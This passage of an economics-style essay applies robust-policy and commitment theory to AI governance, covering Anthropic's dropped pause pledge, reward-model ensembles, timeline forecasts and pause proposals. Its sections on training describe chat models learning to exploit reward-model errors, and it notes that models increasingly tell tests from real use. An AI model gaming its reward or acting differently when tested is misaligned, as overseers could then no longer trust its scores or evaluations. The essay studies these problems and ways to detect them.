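In Brainard's analysis, doubt about how well a tool works is a reason to rely on it less. A developer that is unsure how often its classifiers fail could follow the San Francisco Fed's advice to central banks and start with the tools it understands best, such as limiting who can use a model. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company released with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, even for people with a legitimate need for them. With two forms, a company can lift a precaution for a user it has reason to trust without first proving that the model is harmless.

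A "cannot rule it out" rule can also change a decision abruptly, as in Barlevy's minimax version of Brainard's problem. Under Anthropic's rule, a slightly better test result could similarly move a model from one level of safeguards to the next. This did little harm while the company could manage the next level, but it became a serious problem when the next level might have required the company to stop.

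### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and now separates the safeguards it will adopt regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

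Its main reason was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case for asking others to act, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

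Williams and Freund give another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force a pause, the company had an incentive not to declare it. Central banks are less exposed to this problem because a statistics agency usually measures inflation, whereas Anthropic both measured the danger and might have had to pause if it found any.

The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Its escape clause, in a footnote, originally covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that the whole commitment was conditional in principle, but say Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and didn't correct people who believed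 this.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allows for delay in two situations, both involving models capable enough to do or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. The July 2026 version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic also promised to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months and to grade itself on a list of non-binding safety goals.

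Critics think this gives up too much. Williams and Freund argue that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led others to act. Reporting that the risk is too high while defending the model's release would not have the same effect. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

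In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories, including Oliver Hart, a Nobel-winning economist of contracts, accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself after itself warning that such AI could escape human control. They also said it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center cited the dropped pause commitments and accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company wanted a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's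 culture clash*).

Critics are right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but it is unfair to say it did so quietly, since the company published its reasons on the day the change took effect. It also kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

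### How far the economics of commitment fits

Anthropic's change resembles the problem of commitment and discretion. A developer can promise to pause in order to influence competitors and governments, but it has a reason to break the promise if they don't respond. Similarly, a central bank has a reason to break its promise of high interest rates once workers have agreed their wages. Either promise has less effect if others expect it to be broken.

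But AI developers, unlike central banks, have competitors, whose response can determine whether keeping a promise to pause reduces harm. Suppose a pause reduces expected harm by 10 if the other developers join it and increases it by 4 if they don't. On average, pausing helps only if the chance that they join is above 29%. Keeping the promise increases expected harm by 2.6 if others doubt it and the chance stays at 10%, but reduces expected harm by 1.6 if they believe it and the chance rises to 40%.

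These invented numbers illustrate what the two sides disagree about. Anthropic's argument is strong if competitors would go ahead whatever it did, since even a perfectly credible promise can then do harm, while the critics' argument is strong if a credible promise would have changed what competitors or governments did. The evidence so far is indirect. Williams and Freund report that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic and that the frameworks informed laws in several places. So Anthropic's example did influence others, but adopting a framework requires a company to give up much less than pausing does.

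A developer that promises to pause only if its competitors do too avoids the harm from pausing alone. But if every developer makes this promise, they could all pause, or they could all wait for someone else to pause first. The outcome depends on whether each can check what the others are doing. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions apply and will have to use its judgement.

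Central banks also build credibility by keeping promises repeatedly in public. Anthropic never had to pause under the old policy, so nobody had seen whether it would. It could also change the promise, whereas many central banks can't rewrite the goals the law sets for them. A private policy is therefore a weaker commitment than a central bank's mandate, even when the company is sincere.

New Zealand's central bank had no clause that let it end its cheap loans early. Anthropic did have an escape clause, but most people overlooked it. A developer that includes an escape clause should state it as prominently as the promise and let outsiders judge whether its conditions apply. This would make the promise sound weaker, but the developer would lose less trust if it ever had to use the clause.

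### Training against the most pessimistic scorer

The closest technical parallel to robust policy is in how developers train chat models. Training makes a chat model more likely to write answers that score well. People can't score millions of answers, so developers use a reward model, a second AI system trained to predict which answers people prefer. Like a central bank's reference model, the reward model is partly wrong. An answer it overrates gets as much reward as a good one, so the chat model tends to learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

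One remedy is to train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of their scores. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin criterion, with reward models in place of probability distributions. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Average | Lowest | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 6 | **6** |
| Exploits a flaw in scorer 1 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
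| Exploits a flaw in all three | 8 | 9 | 8 | **8.3** | **8** | 3 |

If the model can write only the first two answers, the exploit ranks higher by average score and the sound answer ranks higher by lowest score. But if the model finds the third answer, both methods reward that answer.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested the remedy in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. In one test, the chat model wrote many answers and kept the one with the best score. Judging each answer by the lowest score it received almost eliminated the exploitation of scoring errors. A milder method, which subtracts a penalty when the scorers disagree, had the same effect. It resembles Kuester and Wieland's mixture of expected and worst loss. In reinforcement learning, where the chat model learns from the scores, the remedy worked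 best with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty uses relative entropy, the measure Hansen and Sargent use to restrain the opponent in their game. Because it restrains the model in training here, it is closer to the Norges Bank researchers' penalty for straying from a simple rule.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that groups of scorers did better when their training differed from the first stage onward than when it differed only in the last stage. But even in the more varied groups, the scorers shared some errors, which the chat models learned to exploit. Economists face the same weakness when their rival models share an error.

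Suppose each of three scorers overrates a certain kind of bad answer 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three overrate it 0.1% of the time. If half of each scorer's errors come from a flaw that all three share, they all overrate it just over 5% of the time. Adding a hundred more scorers with the same flaw would not bring this below 5%. Training makes the problem worse, because it pushes the model towards answers that all the scorers overrate.

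Two 2025 papers suggest that buying scorers from different companies won't fully solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Neither result is about the worst-case method, but both matter to it because developers increasingly use language models as scorers.

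A developer can look for errors shared by the scorers used in training by keeping one source of judgement out of training, preferably human graders or a scorer built differently. If the lowest score from the training group keeps rising while the held-out scores fall, the model is probably exploiting a flaw the whole group shares.

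## What carries over to AI regulators

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, does not recommend which mistake to prefer.

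The ECB faced a similar choice in 2021 and 2022. It had reason to wait if the energy shock would fade and to raise rates forcefully if inflation would become entrenched, but it had to choose before it knew which would happen. It could, however, raise its rate a little and reconsider a few weeks later. Bengio and colleagues point out that major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. If a law takes three years, a government that waits until the danger is clear before starting gives it three more years to grow. The case for acting early therefore depends on how soon dangerous AI might arrive, and forecasters disagree about that by decades.

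### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its AI timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

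In a survey that ran from April to May, a panel of AI experts gave much later dates for a similar milestone (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

| | Lifland and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI can do | Beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | Beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job |
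| Other conditions | Nobody deliberately slows development much | It is on sale, costs at most five times as much as human labour, and most of the panel agrees that it exists |
| Forecast | 35–65% before 2028 | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that the milestone arrives this century. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, the chance that it arrives by 2039 is about 20%, and that chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a slightly earlier median of 2047.

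The difference between the two definitions explains part of the gap. The AI Futures Project requires a more capable system, which by itself should make its date later. But a company could use such a system privately for some time before selling it at the panel's price, and the panel would then have to agree on what it was seeing. These conditions might explain a few years of the gap, but hardly two decades.

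There is good reason to doubt both forecasts. Less than three months before the November update, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the group now thinks has happened. The new forecast relies heavily on one estimate, by the testing organisation METR, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice the historical rate. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) records that the group's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. The panel answered before METR made its estimate. It expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability, and a model passed three hours while the survey was still open.

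The earlier forecast assumes that governments don't deliberately slow development, much as a central bank's forecast may assume unchanged interest rates. This matters for anyone using the forecast to justify a rule, because if governments do slow development and 2027 passes without the predicted events, that won't show that the forecasters were wrong.

### Wait, test or halt

Suppose a government can wait, require safety tests or halt AI development, but doesn't know which of three models is right. In the first, progress is slow and benign. In the second, it is fast and dangerous. In the third, a halt moves the work to less careful developers elsewhere. The losses in this example are invented.

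| | Wait | Require tests | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if progress is slow and benign | 0 | 5 | 35 |
| Loss if progress is fast and dangerous | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Loss if a halt moves the work elsewhere | 50 | 45 | 90 |
| Worst loss, first two models | 100 | 40 | **35** |
| Largest regret, first two models | 90 | **30** | 35 |
| Worst loss, all three models | 100 | **45** | 90 |
| Largest regret, all three models | 90 | **30** | 45 |

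With only the first two models, minimax selects the halt. Minimax regret selects tests, because a halt would forgo 35 if progress is benign. Adding the third model switches minimax to tests as well, however unlikely that model is.

A Bayesian government changes its mind more gradually. With the first two models, it waits if the chance of fast and dangerous progress is below about 8%, requires tests if the chance is between 8% and 50%, and halts above that. If it gives the third model a 20% chance, it halts only once the chance of fast and dangerous progress reaches 55%. If it gives the third model more than a 40% chance, it never halts.

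Both camps therefore have reason to dispute which models belong in the table. Opponents of a halt can argue that the second column of forecasts is far more credible than the first, and remove fast, dangerous progress from the table as speculation. Supporters can reply that work moves elsewhere only if a halt leaves somebody out. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would leave fewer places for the work to go. They also warn that if an American company builds a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method, so they think going ahead without a halt may also benefit careless developers.

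An economic model of competing AI companies only partly supports the third model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which three companies race from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts. Each company gains from arriving first but counts only its own share of the danger. The race lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%.

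If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. So in this model, restraint by one company does less good than a common rule, but unlike the halt in the table, it doesn't make matters worse. However, Gan assumes that the three companies are equally careful, and a rival that took more risks could reverse the result. The 18 months and the 75% also come from the AI Futures Project, so the model can't be used to settle an argument with people who reject that group's assumptions.

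### Learning by waiting or by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast to adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. The new technology grows faster than the old one and can spread to every sector, but a disaster may reveal it to be harmful, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes the technology look safer, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster.

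In the paper's example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, causes damage of one to five times a sector's output, and leaves half the sectors that use the technology unable to stop using it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage, and because most of the benefit lies in the future, so a short delay gives up little of it. Learning is also slow, since 20 years without a disaster lower the chance that the technology is disastrous only from 20% to about 8%.

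All this assumes that danger becomes known over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that many harms appear only in use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 3. If AI is harmful, the harm appears in the first period with a probability equal to the share of the economy that uses AI. Gans's model then gives these first-period adoption levels.

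| | 25% chance of harm | 35% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything | Full | None |
| Use reveals harm, and users can stop | Full | Full |
| Use reveals harm, but users can't stop | 75% | 46% |

At a 35% chance, AI does more harm than good on average, yet full adoption is best if users can stop, because they can quit after a bad first period and avoid a second. If they can't stop, an optimist should hold back somewhat and a pessimist should still try the technology on a limited scale.

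People disagree largely because they have different harms in mind. An employer can discover that a hiring tool is biased by using it, and can then drop it. With an engineered virus or an AI that escapes control, the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself. Regulators have to learn about such harms from tests, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay is strongest where learning by use is too dangerous, but there it depends on laboratories being able to learn something during the delay.

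A third group of economists changed its recommendation as its model developed. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself. When tests are cheap, combining them with liability for harm came close to the best outcome. In a later version with the same title (2026), they allow developers and regulators to disagree about the risks. Taxes on harm then fail, because the regulator can't see what each developer believes. Suppose a product could do harm of 100, and the regulator puts the chance at 10% but the developer puts it at 1%. If the developer would be charged the full 100 for the harm, it expects to pay 1 on average, while the regulator would want it to expect to pay 10.

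Their new policy has two stages. The regulator first decides whether a product can go straight to the public or must be tried in a restricted setting, known as a sandbox. It then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the product. The policy reaches the best outcome in their model, but it will do less well if the product behaves differently in the sandbox than in public use.

### Guarantees against the worst case

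In these Bayesian models, somebody always starts with a probability. A few recent papers instead look for rules with the best worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator that doesn't know what a company will privately learn about its technology, or how little the company cares about harm to others. Their answer is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period and which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a similar result for quotas that tighten or loosen as the regulator's beliefs change.

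The cap guarantees the public at least as good a result as the regulator could get by choosing the pace itself. If the company goes slower than the cap allows, it must have seen bad news or want to wait for more information. Since the model assumes the company is bolder than the public, the public would also want to go slower.

However, the worst case in this model covers only uncertainty about the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that everyone starts with the same probability that the technology is harmful, but the two forecasting camps disagree about that probability. A regulator could use their result to choose the form of a rule but would still have to decide how strict to make it.

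In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies worst-case reasoning to a different unknown, the productivity of safety research. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling close to the 1% per company that the AI Futures Project suggests. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't take the lead. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to reduce the final model's danger by a factor of about 57 before that model can meet the ceiling. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months even if all computing power goes to safety research. Development can last at most 30 months, so if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

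Gan describes a policy that works if the regulator can rule that out by a sufficient margin. The company first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken. Because its computing power has grown in the meantime, development takes a smaller share of it and the rest can go to safety. At the lowest productivity this policy can tolerate, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

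Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units, so a regulator can't rule out the bad range. It is in the same position as the economists who found that every rule failed in their worst case. It should decide and announce in advance which promise it would break, the ceiling or the deadline. Otherwise, a government that has promised both will have to choose under pressure, when a rival seems about to catch up.

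### Europe's delay and the evidence it postponed

The EU's AI Act places duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, law enforcement and running critical infrastructure. The first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment took effect that delayed the duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

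Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports holding back AI where it could do most harm until it looks safer, and they cited the Act's high-risk category as an example. Gans's model gives more support to the delay in applying the high-risk rules, because many of these harms show up in use, and an employer or a police force can usually stop using a tool. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were also late, and enforcing unclear duties could have entrenched poor practice.

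But society learns from use only if somebody keeps records, and the postponed duties include record-keeping. The EU could have delayed the more demanding requirements without delaying that one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers, recommends reporting by leading developers to generate evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that China, the EU and the United States have begun introducing such measures, including incident reports and whistleblower protection.

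The earlier table suggests how valuable such evidence could be. With a 30% chance of fast and dangerous progress, and leaving out the third model, requiring tests is the best choice, with an expected loss of 15.5. A government that knew which model was right would wait or halt accordingly, with an expected loss of 3. Reports that identified the right model in time would be worth up to 12.5, more than twice what tests lose when progress is benign. Real reports would reveal much less, and a company might leave out the most important facts, but even a fraction of that value could justify a modest reporting duty. This weakens the evidence dilemma, since a government can act early to collect evidence without yet acting on the danger.

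### Compute thresholds

Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The EU, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators like this measure because a company knows it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

The computing power used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its danger, much as an early estimate of the output gap is an imperfect guide to inflation. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which doesn't count towards training. Training also becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two thirds a year, then in three years developers could match a model that only just reaches the regulator's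 threshold today using 1/27 of the computing power. A fixed threshold would miss the new model.

Central banks deal with a noisy indicator by reacting to it less and looking at others too. A regulator can do the same by using the threshold to decide which models to examine, then using tests and reports of real use to decide what to do next. A wrong threshold then leads to an unnecessary test or a missed one, and the regulator can add other triggers to catch the models it misses. If a ban depended on the same threshold, a measurement error would keep a product off the market needlessly or leave a danger unexamined.

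### Proposals for a pause or a ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects in its title to the bill's breadth, and reports that Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

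The full bill resembles the halt in the table. It does best if progress is fast and dangerous and worst if the work moves abroad, so its value depends heavily on whether other countries would join. The narrower ban targets the process that could make progress fast, and it would do less harm if progress turned out benign. It would also be harder to enforce, because much AI research is software engineering and inspectors would have to tell an AI that is improving its successor from one that is fixing ordinary code.

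A pause also needs a rule for what happens when it ends. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, which makes research about twice as fast. By Gan's equations, if companies pause for a year at the start and then return to their old habits, they finish the 18-month path in about 11 months. The pause therefore delays the final system by only about five months, rather than the year a legislature might expect, though companies would still have had a year for safety research if they used it for that. Some of the AI Futures Project's other ideas would keep working after a pause would have ended, such as reserving 25% of computing power for published safety research or making AI researchers use models that are nine months old.

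So far the US government has chosen a gentler approach. On 29 September 2026 five large AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. Even forcing every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety would leave the chance of catastrophe at about 54% in that model.

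Companies may still slow down by choice. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news reports, recorded in early December that Anthropic had delayed training its next model over safety concerns and that OpenAI had called for a slower pace without giving details. Actual delays by OpenAI and others would count against the third model, but a few weeks of restraint by one company is too little evidence.

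### When companies expect a delay

The EU changed its dates six days before the duties began, so companies that had prepared on time gained little from doing so, and others will have noticed. Suppose preparing costs a company 10, and being unprepared when the rule applies costs 30. The company should prepare if it thinks the rule has more than a one-in-three chance of applying on time. Most companies will prepare if they put that chance at 90%, but few will if one postponement has lowered it to 30%. The government then finds that industry isn't ready, which gives it a reason to postpone again.

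This is the problem of discretion that central banks face with wage bargains. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe two more versions. A company that knows the regulator can't commit itself may change its pace to influence the next rule. And once a technology is in wide use, the regulator may no longer want to enforce a limit that made sense when it was announced. Their adaptive speed limit avoids both problems. Of the rules with their worst-case guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. That result is more reassuring for caps that move with the evidence than for fixed dates that a legislature sets years ahead.

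Rules can also do harm before they take effect. Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it seemed that courts might extend product liability. A government that threatens strict rules and keeps moving the date could discourage useful products and still leave companies unprepared. It would do better to tie delays to a public condition, such as the publication of technical standards, and promise a fixed period for compliance after that. Companies could then track progress toward the condition instead of guessing what politicians will do.

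### Would an independent regulator help?

Many countries made their central banks independent so that governments couldn't cut interest rates before an election. The legislature or government usually sets the goal, and the bank chooses the rate. An AI regulator with similar protection could keep to unpopular rules more easily, and it could change them faster than a legislature.

The arrangement works partly because people can check the results. A statistics agency publishes inflation every month, and the public can see whether the bank is missing its target. Nobody can observe the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe. If the true risk were 1% a month, a year would pass without disaster 89% of the time. If it were 5%, five times the AI Futures Project's suggested limit, that would still happen 54% of the time. A regulator could therefore be far too lax for years without anyone being able to show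 it.

The regulator would also depend on the companies for much of its information. Bengio and colleagues report that developers withhold much information about their training data, safety problems and internal test results. Gans discusses Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for licensed private regulators, which companies would have to hire and governments would judge by their results. These regulators would bring in more expertise, but they would have a reason to please the companies that pay them.

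A deeper difficulty is that halting AI development is more a value judgment than a technical decision. Choosing the losses in the table means weighing medical research, jobs and national defence against a disaster whose probability experts can't agree on. An unelected committee has no better claim than anyone else to make that choice. Central banks have much less freedom to make such choices because society has already set their goals.

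A legislature could still delegate part of the work. An independent body could run tests, collect incident reports, publish rival forecasts with their past errors, and tighten or relax testing duties within limits set by law. It could also have the power to stop a particular release for, say, 90 days, after which the ban would lapse unless elected politicians renewed it. The body could then respond within days to a danger that a new law would take years to address, and voters could remove the politicians who decided whether to extend the ban.
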